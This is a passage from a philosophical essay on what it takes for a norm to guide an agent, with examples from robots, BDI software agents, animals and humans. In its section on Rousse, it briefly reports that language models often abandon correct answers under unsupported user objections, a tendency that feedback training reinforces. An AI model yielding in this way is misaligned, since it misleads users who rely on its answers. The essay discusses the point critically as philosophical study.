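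Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel (2026), in *The dialectic of real and ideal in the phenomenology of the normative*, ask whether norms, which nobody can see or touch, are mere mental objects. If each norm existed only in the mind of the person following it, the passenger who thought that students were exempt could not have been wrong. The outer side is therefore essential to Conte and Castelfranchi's account. The passenger's belief is about a rule that the tram company and its other customers maintain, and it is false because they recognise no such exemption.

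### Laws without violations

Some computer scientists have used the word "law" for rules that agents never think about. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted to stop mobile robots from colliding without a central controller or constant negotiation. They imagined separately programmed robots travelling along a grid of lanes, as in a warehouse, to destinations they receive at random times. One of their traffic laws makes every robot follow a single fixed loop that snakes round the whole grid. The robots never collide, even though they cannot detect one another, but on a grid of n by n squares a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach an adjacent square. A more flexible law gets the robots to their destinations much faster, but works only if they can perceive their neighbours.

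In the general version, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action *a* and a condition φ under which the law forbids that action. A function *T*(*s*, *a*, *law*) gives the states that may follow when an agent in state *s* does *a* while the law is in force. If φ is true in *s*, then

*T*(*s*, *a*, *law*) = ∅.

The empty set means that the forbidden action has no outcome in the model. No legal plan includes driving on the left, so the robot doesn't pay a fine for it. Once the designers have fixed the law, they can delete the forbidden transitions, which leaves an ordinary system whose description doesn't mention laws.

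These laws are like the steel channel in the post office. There is still a norm, but it guides people. Shoham and Tennenholtz write that each *programmer* will obey the laws and can assume that the others will too. A programmer who would rather let her robot cut across the grid can keep or break the rule, while the robot has only the plans she gives it.

Tennenholtz (1998) later took deviation into account. He defined a social law as "stable" if it makes deviating irrational for the agents, though they can still break it. This is closer to a human norm, although an agent that calculates only what benefits it needn't represent the law as a law. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) goes further by treating norms as soft constraints. It defines a normative multiagent system as one that represents its norms explicitly and whose agents can decide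 whether to follow them.

Castelfranchi agrees that there is no true norm unless someone could intentionally violate it. The rule against pushing into a queue surely still guides people who are too considerate ever to break it, because their own regard for the rule or for the people waiting stops them. The robot can't turn left because somebody has removed the option, so regard plays no part in its behaviour.

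### A program that can dodge the fare

Engineers can build a program that leaves the option in. Belief-desire-intention (BDI) software is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. The program stores beliefs about its surroundings, goals and a collection of plans, and its intentions are the plans it has selected. In *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues show how to give such a program a norm about tickets much like the one at the tram stop.

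Their agent has to get to work and can walk, share a ride, drive or take public transport. The engineers break the norm into the people it addresses (passengers), the word "must", an aim (having a ticket), a condition (when riding) and a consequence (otherwise pay a fine). They then turn it into an additional goal with three plans. The agent can violate the norm by doing nothing, comply by buying a ticket, or do nothing because it isn't a passenger and the norm doesn't apply. Labels on each plan list its relevant effects. Violation brings a loss of reputation and the cost of the fine, adjusted for the chance of being caught, while compliance costs the price of a ticket but contributes to the public good. When the program runs, it compares the labels with the agent's preferences. The agent may then buy a ticket, ride without one, or decide to drive instead.

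This reproduces much of the man's reasoning at the tram stop. The agent can falsely believe that it is a passenger, and it can choose to violate the norm after considering the consequences. However, the engineers recognised the norm beforehand and translated the word "must" into a choice of template for the plans. The agent is left with options that have advantages and disadvantages. Without the entries for reputation and the public good, it would treat the fine like a surcharge, and if its preferences were only about money, it would resemble Holmes's bad man.

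Prohibitions cause a further difficulty. To obey "do not be on the train without a ticket", an agent has to work out whether its actions would lead to that situation, which BDI platforms don't usually do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest replacing the norm with "do not board without a ticket", which forbids an action the agent can avoid. They acknowledge that the two norms are not equivalent, since a passenger whose ticket blows out of the window after boarding would violate the first but not the second. So to be guided by some norms, an agent has to understand what its actions will bring about as well as its present situation.

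These are limits of one design, and engineers could add a stored statement that passengers are *required* to have tickets. But it is controversial whether storing it would amount to believing it. The answer depends on what gives the statement its content.

### Does content come before norms?

Robert Brandom's account of content may make the argument from error circular. In *Articulating Reasons*, he holds that we should understand the content of a belief first through its role in reasoning. A parrot that has learned to say "green" doesn't treat anything as following from that. A person who calls a lime green has committed herself to its being coloured and to its not being red, and others can ask for her reasons. On this view, to believe something is to have such commitments, so only someone already bound by norms of reasoning can have beliefs.

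Brandom (1999), in *Modality Normativity and Intentionality*, notes that talk of obligation resembles talk of the mind. Someone can owe an ox without owing any particular one, just as she can want an ox without wanting any particular one. This resemblance is weak evidence that either depends on the other. Philosophers had earlier found similar logical features in talk about possibility and necessity, and had tried to use them to understand intentionality.

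If Brandom is right, guidance requires content and content requires being bound by norms. If being bound also requires a capacity for guidance, the requirements are circular. Norm-bearers could still need intentionality, since two things can exist while each requires the other, as buyers and sellers do. But we could not use intentionality as an independent test, by first finding out whether the cart has beliefs and then using the answer to decide whether norms can bind it.

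One could break the circle by denying that a system must be able to follow norms to be bound by them. Perhaps norms of reasoning bind a child as soon as her parents treat her as answerable for what she says, and through that treatment she acquires beliefs and then the ability to follow norms. But to treat her this way, the parents have to take her to have said something, and that looks like being in a state with content. They presumably acquired such states from their own parents, which explains how content passes between generations but not how it began.

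Other philosophers start with something simpler than norms. According to causal theories, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. This avoids the circle but makes mistakes hard to explain. If both customers and coat stands reliably trigger the cart's sensor, the sensor's state is apparently about customers or coat stands, so stopping behind a coat stand is no error.

Millikan's theory appeals to biological function. Roughly, a state represents the condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to do what natural selection preserved them for. On this view, a frog that snaps at a plastic pellet has made a mistake, because snapping helped its ancestors survive only when they caught food. The standard is like the one for hearts, and the frog is not subject to a norm in the narrow sense. But the same evolutionary history fits several descriptions of what the frog's state is about,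 including "food", "fly" and "small dark moving thing". Snapping at the pellet is a mistake under only some of these descriptions. The problem is similar to the one about plus and quus, where the same record of past sums fits both rules.

Gonzalez-Cabrera starts from the ways animals control their behaviour. Evolution has fixed some responses, such as a dog salivating at food. A dog can also learn that a bell predicts food and salivate at the bell. In habitual control, an animal repeats actions that were rewarded in the past. In goal-directed control, which he attributes to mammals, it uses a model of what its actions lead to and a representation of its goal. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the food then makes it ill and so loses its value. A rat acting from habit will keep pressing until further experience changes the habit, whereas a goal-directed rat can stop at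 once because its model connects the lever with food it no longer wants.

Gonzalez-Cabrera compares the policies of a goal-directed animal, such as a rat, to hypothetical imperatives like "to get the food, turn left". These policies can succeed or fail by the standard of the animal's own goal, but he doesn't think this makes the rat a follower of social norms. People apply social norms to others as well as themselves, often value compliance for its own sake, and correct violators. In his view, social norms evolved only when our ancestors could share goals as well as have them.

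This is the most practical of the proposals, because experimenters can test for goal-directed control by changing the value of a reward. But it doesn't fully explain content, because it assumes that the rat's model is about the lever and the food. Something like a causal or functional theory still has to explain why the model is about them. The proposal does make it hard to believe that every state with content depends on norms of reasoning, since the rat can be wrong about what the lever will produce even though nobody asks it for reasons.

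Brandom's position is stronger for the contents that social norms require. A rat could perhaps represent a row of bodies, but seeing the row as a queue requires knowing that each person in it has a place and that newcomers go to the end. So a system may need some grasp of norms to represent the situations that social norms cover, even if it can represent other things without one.

### Searle, Dennett and List on machines

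John Searle distinguished original from derived intentionality. The notice at the tram stop has derived intentionality, since it is about tickets only because people use those marks to write about tickets. The man's thought that he needs a ticket is about tickets whether or not anyone interprets it, so its intentionality is original.

Searle held that computer programs have only derived intentionality. In his Chinese room thought experiment of 1980, a man in a room who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following English instructions for manipulating the characters. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. On this view, the ticket agent's entry "passenger" is about passengers because of what its programmers and users mean by it. Searle regarded the brain as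 a machine, and allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers would have original intentionality too.

The argument from error doesn't by itself exclude the cart on these grounds, because a printed timetable has derived content and can still be wrong. To exclude the cart, one has to add that the content must be original. The best reason to add this is that a norm guides a system through what the system itself takes to be the case. If a state of the cart means "customer ahead" only to its engineers, the cart doesn't take anything to be the case.

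Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction between original and derived intentionality. He described a vending machine that accepts American quarters and is then moved to Panama, where its owner uses it to accept quarter-balboas, which are the same size and weight. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been an error in the United States but is correct in Panama, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. What counts as an error therefore depends on what people use the machine for. Dennett argued that human beings are in a similar position, except that natural selection takes the place of the owner. If he is right, people's thoughts are derived too, so having been designed doesn't disqualify the cart.

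Dennett's own test is whether we can predict a system well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he called taking the "intentional stance". *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* quotes his criterion that such a system must be "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. Volcanoes and the solar system do not meet this criterion, because we do better with a "physical stance", explaining them through causes and laws of nature. The cart is borderline at best, since anyone who knows that it stops one metre behind the last body gains little by attributing desires to it. The ticket agent meets the criterion better, because we can predict from its preferences, without reading its code, that it will walk if the fare rises and the office is close.

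Critics often object that the intentional stance makes having beliefs depend on the observer. A programmer who could trace every line of the agent's code wouldn't need to mention its beliefs. Dennett replied that she would miss a real pattern, because she couldn't explain why differently written programs with the same goals behave alike. The stance has a more specific weakness when applied to norms. "It wants to avoid fines" and "it respects the rule about tickets" support the same predictions while inspectors are around. We would have a reason to prefer one description only in a case where their predictions differ, such as on a tram that everyone knows has no inspectors.

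List sets out three conditions for being an intentional agent. The system must have representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. These correspond to the two directions of fit. The system must also be able to act on its environment to pursue its goals in light of its beliefs. List's example is someone who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants to drink tea, and goes to get it.

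These conditions don't require a brain, and List thinks that many animals, autonomous robots and organised groups such as companies can meet them. He argues that we should take the agency of groups literally because we can't explain their behaviour without it, which gives us a provisional reason to think it is real. He suggests that some simpler devices are better seen as tools, and the cart may well be one of them. The ticket agent seems to meet the conditions, since it has a belief about whether it is a passenger, the goal of getting to work, and plans that connect the two.

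List, however, holds that intentional agency is not enough for moral agency, and he describes normative reasoning as a further capacity of adult human beings. An agent can know that there is tea in the kitchen, want it and fetch it without considering that the tea belongs to somebody else.

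## Self-consciousness: judging one's own motives by a norm

Someone who finds a colleague's tea in the kitchen may want it but stop to ask whether she ought to take it. To do this, she has to notice her desire and treat it as something she could act on or not. Kantian philosophers hold that only creatures capable of this have obligations. They call the ability self-consciousness, a word that other writers use for several simpler things.

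### From feeling to reflection

A cat that hears a tin opener expects food, and there is presumably something it is like to be the cat at that moment. This is experience, or phenomenal consciousness. Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, follows phenomenologists such as Jean-Paul Sartre in holding that experience includes a minimal sense of self. On this view, the cat feels its hunger as its own even when it isn't thinking about itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger speculates that there could be experience without any sense of whose it is.

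Some animals also seem to keep track of how certain they are. Monkeys and dolphins, for example, will skip a trial they are likely to get wrong. This is a simple form of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own mental states. But a dolphin can skip a hard trial without considering whether its uncertainty is a good reason to skip it. Reflective self-consciousness is the ability to ask that sort of question about one's own beliefs and desires.

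Christine Korsgaard thinks a being must be reflectively self-conscious to have obligations. Rousse thinks a being must be reflectively self-conscious to answer to others for what it says and does, but that experience alone may be enough to make a creature an object of moral concern. Mark Rowlands thinks an animal can act from moral motives without any reflection. In *Are animals persons?* (2019), he also argues that philosophers have tied personhood to the wrong kind of self-awareness, and that many more animals are persons than philosophers suppose.

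### Korsgaard's argument

In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2004) begins with what people and other animals have in common. In her view, every action involves an incentive, which is something the agent perceives as attractive or threatening, and a principle, which determines what the agent does about it. When a cat sees a mouse, the mouse's movement is the incentive and the cat's principle is to chase small scurrying creatures. Korsgaard calls the cat's response "primitively normative" because the cat has an automatic sense that chasing is called for. The smell of a pie can make a person salivate or go to the kitchen, but only going to the kitchen is an action, because it is the only one of these responses that she takes to be appropriate. Korsgaard thus attributes to cats something close to what Ginsborg attributes to the child who says "42".

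Learning gives an animal more principles. A puppy that has met a porcupine and a beehive will see both as things to avoid. Korsgaard calls such a puppy intelligent but not rational. A rational animal knows in addition that she is afraid of the bees and that her fear inclines her to run. The rest of the argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A self-conscious creature can notice that it is inclined to act in a certain way, and why.
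2. It can therefore ask whether it should act in that way.
3. The inclination cannot answer this question, because the question is about whether to follow the inclination. The creature needs a reason.
4. To accept something as a reason is to endorse acting on it, and this commits the creature to a principle.
5. Norms bind the creature through the principles it reaches by such reflection.

Korsgaard illustrates the third step in her lectures *The Sources of Normativity* (1992). A lawyer's client has died, apparently leaving his money to medical research. Among his papers she finds a more recent will that leaves everything to a worthless nephew, and she could easily suppress it. She would hate herself for doing so. But she has read David Hume, and believes she disapproves of such acts only because they usually undermine the system of justice, which this one would not. So she sets her disapproval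 aside and leans towards doing whatever is most useful. Korsgaard points out that the lawyer can now question usefulness in the same way, since her inclination to be moved by it is no more a reason than her disapproval was.

Korsgaard follows Kant on how such questioning can end. A free will cannot take its law from anything outside itself, including, for Kant, the person's own desires. But it needs some law, because acting for a reason means acting on a principle. The only remaining requirement is that the person can will the principle as a law, which is what Kant's categorical imperative demands. Korsgaard admits that someone could meet this requirement by making it her law to act on the desire of the moment, or to look after her own interests over her whole life. She has moral obligations only if the law covers all rational beings, which Korsgaard argues for separately.

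Suppose the woman in the post office notices that she wants to slip in beside a friend near the counter. If she asks whether everyone could act on the principle of joining friends near the front, she will see that there would soon be no queue to jump. A Kantian can say that the rule binds her even if she never asks, because any rational being who did ask would have to reject the principle. This argument works less well for arbitrary rules, such as a rule that the line forms to the left of the door. Nothing is wrong with a principle of queuing on the right, so the rule can bind her only through a more general principle, such as going along with harmless local arrangements.

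In *Universality and the Reflective Self*, Thomas Nagel questioned the second and third steps of Korsgaard's argument. He asked why the reflective self must decide anything, when it could passively observe what the unreflective self does, and why it must look for reasons if it does decide. Korsgaard has a good answer to the first question. The lawyer has the will in her hand, and as long as she only watches herself, she has not settled what to do with it. The second question is harder. Korsgaard thinks that a person who follows each desire as it comes is already treating it as a reason, and she could say the same of someone who tosses a coin. But if whatever a reflective person does counts as acting on a principle, the claim that a reflective person needs a principle is less informative than it seemed.

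### Why she excludes other animals

In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* (2010), Korsgaard defines "normative self-government" as the capacity to be motivated to do something by the thought that one ought to do it. The definition concerns the form of a motive rather than its content. A chimpanzee that comforts the loser of a fight may want the same thing a kind person would want, but on her view it does not act on the thought that it ought to help.

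She also distinguishes two kinds of self-restraint that might look the same to an observer. A dog can resist a roast on the table if another instinctive response, such as fear of a scolding, is stronger than its appetite. A hungry guest can resist it because she judges that taking it would be wrong, even if no other inclination outweighs her hunger.

According to Korsgaard, we can't expect other animals to regulate their conduct by assessing their principles, because they are not conscious of having any. She concludes that they have no moral obligations, but argues, against Kant, that people have obligations to them. Her distinction between rational and nonrational creatures is conceptual, and she treats the question of which creatures are rational as empirical. She believes that humans are the only rational animals, but allows that some other species might turn out to be rational.

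Her position is less severe than it sounds, because she grants that the cat is guided by its principle in a limited sense, since it takes chasing to be appropriate. But the cat cannot examine the principle and reject it. Her critics dispute whether it must be able to do so for norms to bind it.

### Rousse on making up one's mind

Rousse thinks it is a mistake to picture reflective self-consciousness as a second mind watching the first. Normally, if we ask someone whether he believes that the food truck is closed, he looks at the truck and makes up his mind. Someone who learns from his own behaviour that he has an implicit bias instead discovers a fact about himself, much as a psychologist might, and he has a belief that he doesn't endorse. The same contrast applies to action, where "I'm going to lose my temper" is a prediction about oneself, whereas a promise to stay calm is a commitment.

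For Rousse, reflective self-consciousness is a unified standpoint from which a subject takes a view, holds it to norms of truth and value, and revises it for reasons. Suppose the sky darkens, people start to hurry and the food truck's window closes. These impressions become evidence that the truck is closed only when one subject brings them together in a judgment. If the window reopens, that subject ought to withdraw the judgment. Kant similarly wrote that the "I think" must be able to accompany all of a person's representations.

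Rousse then proposes four criteria for a machine with this kind of standpoint, which he limits to questions of what to believe:

- It keeps track of its commitments, storing what it has asserted as positions that it can later defend or withdraw.
- It detects conflicts among these commitments, and between them and new evidence.
- It has an intrinsic motivation towards truth, so that it resolves conflicts in order to get things right and not merely to produce a more satisfying reply.
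- It revises a commitment when an encounter with the world shows that the commitment was wrong, and the revision lasts.

He argues that current language models do not meet this condition. They often give up a correct answer when a user objects, even without evidence, and training on human feedback encourages this. A model that writes "You are right, I was mistaken" has produced a suitable reply, but in his view it has not withdrawn a commitment. In standard use, it also does not carry what it picks up in one conversation into the next.

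Memory and conflict detection are engineering problems, and Rousse points to research on both. His argument depends mainly on another criterion, intrinsic motivation towards truth. His best evidence that models lack it is that they yield to unsupported objections, but resisting such objections would not prove that a model has it, since engineers could train a model to be stubborn. Yielding only to good evidence would not prove it either, because a system rewarded solely for accuracy would learn to do that too. Rousse wants the system to revise its view *because* the view was mistaken, in a sense of "because" that goes beyond cause and effect, and he doesn't explain how anyone could detect this. The same difficulty arises for people, but we usually assume that they have this motivation.

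### Rowlands on control

In the lecture *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, Rowlands (2012) describes an elephant called Grace who came across Eleanor, the dying matriarch of another family. Grace lifted Eleanor to her feet and tried to make her walk. When Eleanor fell again, Grace shrieked, tried unsuccessfully to raise her, and stayed beside her for an hour as it got dark. A Kantian might say that Grace's feelings simply caused her to act, and that she had no control over them because she could not examine them. On this view, since "ought" implies "can", it makes no sense to say that she should have acted on her feelings or resisted them, so they were not moral motives.

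Rowlands disputes the step from examining a motive to controlling it. He and Susana Monsó present the objection as a dilemma in *Animals as Reflexive Thinkers*. Suppose an angry man steps back and judges his anger. If he controls this judgment, we have assumed the control that reflection was supposed to explain. If he does not, the judgment may drive him just as the anger did, and it is a mystery how it could give him control over the anger. They call the belief that higher-order thoughts can supply what lower-order states lack the "miracle-of-the-meta".

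A common reply is that reflection gives control when it takes place in the right conditions, such as the absence of distorting influences. Rowlands and Monsó answer that the man does not control these conditions either, and may not even know whether they hold. Rousse would instead reply that if reflecting means making up one's mind, the judgment is not a further event that happens to the man and then has to be controlled. But this seems to describe control rather than explain where it comes from.

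The objection succeeds against the claim that reflection gives people ultimate control over their motives, but it is weaker against the more modest claim that reflection can improve how they act. A second look at one's anger can catch mistakes that the anger would have led to, just as proofreading improves a manuscript even though nobody checks the proofreading. Korsgaard's argument also doesn't depend entirely on control. If being guided by a norm means acting on the thought that one ought to, a creature that can't have that thought can't be guided by a norm, however well it controls itself.

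To show that unreflective motives can be moral, Rowlands imagines a man called Myshkin, after the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin helps people because he delights in their happiness and hates their suffering, but he cannot ask whether his feelings are the right ones. Another man, Marlow, whose judgments are reliably correct, carefully examines what Myshkin feels and does in each situation and always judges it to be right. Rowlands concludes that it would be unreasonable to deny that Myshkin has moral motives, especially if his feelings are produced by unconscious processes that embody good reasons.

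This conclusion is plausible, but Myshkin may be like the rat that frees its companion from water, with a good motive but no norm guiding him. Philosophers also disagree about whether he would be responsible for his actions. Schrynemakers, in *Animal Morality*, argues that animals have enough control to act morally because they unconsciously select among their motives, but are not fully responsible because they are not aware of their reasons as reasons. Nicolas Delon, in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, asks why animals should escape responsibility if they do act for moral reasons.

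### Toddlers, rescuers and justification

Korsgaard's requirement seems to exclude many people. Toddlers do not stand back from their desires and ask whether to endorse them, and some adults with severe cognitive disabilities never can. Other adults can but often don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animal normativity notes that we praise people who rush to save a stranger without thinking and blame people who act in a rage.

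Rousse answers that the capacities matter even when people are not using them. We mostly act out of habit, and we reflect only when something goes wrong or someone challenges us. The rescuer could have stopped to think, and can explain herself afterwards. This is a good answer for most adults, and it fits the view that a person who breaks a norm is bound by it because she could have followed it.

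It does not help with toddlers, who have not yet developed the capacity. Korsgaard holds that infants are rational beings whose reason is still undeveloped, and that this doesn't affect their standing. But standing concerns how others should treat them, so it does not follow that a baby is already bound to wait its turn, any more than a future doctor is already bound to treat patients. A defender of the requirement should probably accept that rules bind small children only in part, and that parents who say "we don't push" are partly teaching the rule and partly pretending that it already binds the child.

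It may be better to drop the idea of a single threshold for moral agency. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025), in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, argues against threshold views and separates the capacities for knowing what is right from those for self-control. For example, a three-year-old may know that she should wait but be unable to.

Another objection is that Kantians confuse what justifies a norm with what it takes to be moved by one. Reflection may explain why moral obligations have authority, but someone can think that murder is wrong without being able to say why. Similarly, the woman in the queue can think that newcomers have to go to the back without ever asking whether she should obey the rule.

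Korsgaard does not accept the distinction. In *The Sources of Normativity*, she argues that endorsing a motive on reflection is what moral agents themselves do when they decide whether it gives them a reason, and not just a way for philosophers to justify morality. Her example of the lawyer shows that people sometimes do this, and that doubts about a norm's justification can weaken its hold on them. But most people in a queue have no such doubts. The lawyer's case suggests that a reflective person can lose a reason by questioning it, but it does not suggest that she must question a reason before she can have it.

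### Between the wanton and the reflective agent

Another argument for Korsgaard's requirement is that a creature without reflection would have no control over which of its desires it acted on. Harry Frankfurt, an American philosopher, called such a creature a "wanton". In his example, two drug addicts both want the drug, but one wants this desire not to move him to act. Frankfurt called this kind of wish a second-order volition. The other addict, the wanton, has no second-order volitions and doesn't care which of his desires moves him.

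Korsgaard holds that an animal is a wanton but a person cannot be one. A person who acts on every passing desire treats each desire as a reason. This commits that person to a principle, and the commitment counts as a second-order volition.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elisabeth Camp and Eli Shupe (2017) and Laura Danón (2026) deny that every agent is either a wanton or fully reflective. Gonzalez-Cabrera's goal-directed rat falls in between. It does more than follow its strongest habit, but it does not ask whether wanting food is a good reason to press levers. If creatures like this exist, then showing that an animal isn't a Kantian agent does not show that it is merely driven by its desires. Some of these creatures might also follow norms, though the rat gives no sign of doing so.

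### Noticing one's own mistake

A weaker requirement would be that a system represent itself as subject to a norm and notice when it has broken the norm. The system would not have to ask whether the norm deserves to be followed or whether its own motives are good.

Some self-representation seems necessary. The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that the torn sack was his own. Until then he knew that somebody was spilling sugar and ought to stop, but this only led him to look for someone else. Similarly, a woman who rejoins a queue after filling in a form may see that somebody is standing ahead of people who arrived earlier, but she will move back only when she realises that she is that person.

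Donald Davidson's account of surprise suggests that noticing a mistake requires thoughts about one's own thoughts. In his example, a man who finds no coin in his pocket is surprised only if he becomes aware that his earlier belief was false, which takes a belief about a belief. Rowlands and Monsó reply that surprise requires only a mechanism that detects a mismatch between what was expected and what is there. Their example is a dog called Hugo, who goes out for his nightly walk, finds a large bullfrog on the patio and freezes for about thirty seconds. Hugo can detect the mismatch without comparing two of his beliefs.

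A creature could perhaps notice its own violations just as simply, by detecting a mismatch between what it is doing and what is to be done. *Metacognition, Agency, and Errors*, a post on the philosophy blog Brains, suggests that recognising and repairing errors is key to being an agent. But the two mismatches differ in direction of fit: Hugo should change his expectations about the patio, whereas the woman should change where she is standing. If a system responded to every mismatch by revising its expectations, then after unexpectedly finding itself at the front of the queue, it would expect to be there next time. To notice a violation as a violation, it has to treat its own conduct as what went wrong.

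The delivery cart could be improved to do something similar. Suppose it records the order in which customers arrive, including itself, and finds that a sensor fault has put it ahead of a man who arrived first. It moves behind him and marks its earlier move as an error. The cart now has a simple model of itself, and it corrects its conduct rather than its record. It cannot ask whether queuing is fair, but most customers don't ask this either. A critic could still deny that the norm guides the cart, because the record is about customers only because its engineers interpret it that way, or because the cart treats its position as incorrect only in the way a thermostat treats a room as too cold. These are doubts about whether the cart has thoughts at all, and making it more reflective would not obviously remove them.

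### Whether experience is needed

Presumably the improved cart feels nothing when it is in the wrong place. None of the five steps in Korsgaard's argument mentions feeling, although she assumes that the creatures she describes are conscious. A system might register its inclinations, test them against a principle and act on the result without experiencing anything. It would then be a moral agent, but nobody could wrong it. Rousse reports that Eric Schwitzgebel and Peter Railton have both speculated about machines that can follow norms but have no experience.

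Some theories of consciousness rule out a reflective machine without experience. According to the higher-order thought theory, a mental state such as pain is conscious because the person has a thought about it, in this case that she is in pain. If so, a machine that really had thoughts about its own states would have experience too. Rowlands and Monsó reject the theory with the same dilemma they use about control. If the higher-order thought is itself conscious, the theory presupposes the consciousness it is meant to explain, and if it isn't, it is mysterious how the thought could make anyone aware of the pain.

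Rousse thinks that human reflection depends on experience, and that a machine without experience would lack something important even if it behaved well. It could not care about being wrong or wronged, because it would have nothing at stake. This view is in tension with his criteria, which he presents as functional requirements for engineers to aim at. If the criterion of motivation towards truth requires only a standing tendency to seek and correct errors, a machine could meet it without feeling anything. If it requires the kind of caring that depends on experience, then tracking commitments and detecting conflicts, however well a machine did them, would not show that it had met the criterion.

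Self-consciousness in the functional sense seems to be enough for a norm to guide someone. A person who corrects her grammar or moves back in a queue often feels nothing in particular, but the rule still explains what she does. Experience matters more to some of the ways people hold each other to norms. A customer who scolds the woman for pushing in expects her to feel embarrassed, and would probably think it pointless to scold the cart.

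## Recognising roles and social functions

The man who scolds the woman for pushing in takes her to be a customer. If she were the clerk coming back from lunch, she could walk past the whole line without breaking any rule. The queue rule applies to people differently depending on their role, a social position that carries duties and powers and that different individuals can occupy. Some philosophers and psychologists think a system must be able to recognise roles before norms can bind it. One could also require it to understand the social functions that norms serve. These are separate abilities, and the case for requiring a system to recognise roles is much stronger.

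### Functions that nobody notices

A social function is what a person, thing or practice does for a group, whether or not anyone in the group knows about it. Tomasello (2020), in *The role of roles in uniquely human cognition and sociality*, points out that people speak of the role of the queen bee in the hive, or of rivers in a rainforest, although neither bees nor rivers know they are playing one. The sociologist Robert Merton called a function of a social practice "manifest" if the participants intend and recognise it, and "latent" if they don't. His best-known example was the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, which don't bring rain but may hold the group together by giving its scattered members a regular occasion to meet.

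Castelfranchi's child brushes his teeth without having heard of decay, but his mother knows the purpose of her rule. A norm with a latent function can guide people even though none of them knows that function. Suppose a man attends a funeral in his wife's home village, where guests may not leave until the widow has eaten. The custom may keep the mourners together long enough to make up old quarrels, but neither he nor anyone in the village has ever thought about that. He is hungry and bored, but he stays because he is a guest and the widow hasn't eaten yet. The norm guides him as much as it would guide an anthropologist who had worked out its function.

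Some norms have no useful function to recognise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even when a norm could serve a goal, this is usually not why it emerged, and that many norms are inefficient or widely unpopular. People still follow such norms and blame one another for breaking them.

Knowing a rule's purpose helps with hard cases. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a park without specifying whether bicycles or toy cars count. Someone who knows that the council wants a quiet, safe park can make a sensible decision about toy cars. But this purpose is manifest, since the council had it in mind. And someone who doesn't know it still knows not to drive a lorry across the grass.

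### X counts as Y

John Searle's theory of institutions is about functions that do depend on recognition. The steel channel in the post office would keep customers in order by its shape alone, but a strip of tape on the floor can do so only because customers accept it as the place to wait. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle calls this a "status function", which a person or thing can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. People usually create status functions by applying a rule of the form "X counts as Y in context C".

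In football, for example, Ines (X) counts as the referee (Y) in Saturday's match (C). Play stops only when she blows her whistle, even if a spectator has a louder one. Her status gives her what Searle calls "deontic powers", which include duties as well as rights. She may send a player off, and she must apply the rules equally to both teams. When she watches another match from the stands on Sunday, she has neither this right nor this duty.

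People can also apply the formula to its own results. In Searle's example, making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence. In the right circumstances, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, the promise counts as entering into a contract, and the contract counts as getting married. He thinks such sequences, together with the connections between institutions, are enough to explain governments, universities and credit cards.

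Searle later allowed exceptions to the formula. Colleagues who won't decide anything until Sally arrives have made her the boss, even if they have no rule about who counts as the boss. Most money is only a record in a bank's computer, so there is no coin or note to serve as X. He claims more generally that people create and maintain all status functions by representing them as existing, much as a chairperson ends a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned. Frank Hindriks, in *Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* (2013), objects that Searle overestimates the role of language. Sally's case seems to support Hindriks, because her colleagues never have to mention her position. Searle would count their treatment of her as a representation, but this makes his claim about language much weaker.

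Deontic powers give those who recognise them reasons that don't depend on what they want. A player whom Ines sends off has a reason to leave even if he wants to stay on. In *Status functions and institutional facts*, Searle adds that, as far as we know, no non-human animal can act on its obligations and against its desires. This empirical claim about animals doesn't follow from his theory of institutions.

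### Taking someone to be the referee

Searle's theory suggests an argument that a grasp of roles is necessary, at least for norms that mention them:

1. Some norms give people duties towards whoever occupies a role. For example, a player must leave the pitch when the referee sends him off.
2. This norm guides a player only if he leaves because the referee has sent him off, and not because a woman in black has shouted at him.
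3. To leave for that reason, he has to take her to be the referee.
4. If a norm can bind only those it could guide, norms about roles bind only systems that can take someone to occupy a role.

One way to test whether a system recognises a role is to replace the person who occupies it. Suppose Ines, the referee, is injured at half-time and another official takes over. A player who understands the role will obey the new referee and ignore anything Ines shouts from the bench, but a dog that has learned to run off the pitch at the sound of Ines's voice will keep responding to her.

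The funeral guest meets the requirement without knowing what the custom does for the village. He knows who the widow is, that he is a guest, and what guests owe widows. A second visitor who doesn't know whose funeral it is may stay just as long by copying his neighbour. The rule about widows doesn't guide him, although another rule might, such as doing as others do when abroad.

People can recognise a role without having a theory of it, so the argument is compatible with Searle's remark that status functions tend to work best when people are unaware of them. People take money and public offices for granted, but a shopper still knows that she should pay the cashier and not the man stacking shelves, even if she has never considered that the cashier's position depends on other people's acceptance. Subjects who believed that God had appointed their king were wrong about where his authority came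 from, but they knew who the king was and what he could order them to do.

The argument covers only some norms, since rules like "do not stare at strangers" apply to everybody, whatever their role. Tomasello describes being a group member in good standing as the most basic role, which would make every social norm a norm about a role. But a girl can stop staring because one mustn't stare, without thinking of herself as a group member.

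### Bicchieri's definition of a social norm

Bicchieri gives her full definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). It covers situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperating. A rule is a social norm in a population, for situations of a certain type, if enough members meet two conditions:

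1. They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
2. They prefer to conform to it in those situations, provided they believe both that enough other people conform and that enough other people think they ought to conform. Some members will also need to believe that these people want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

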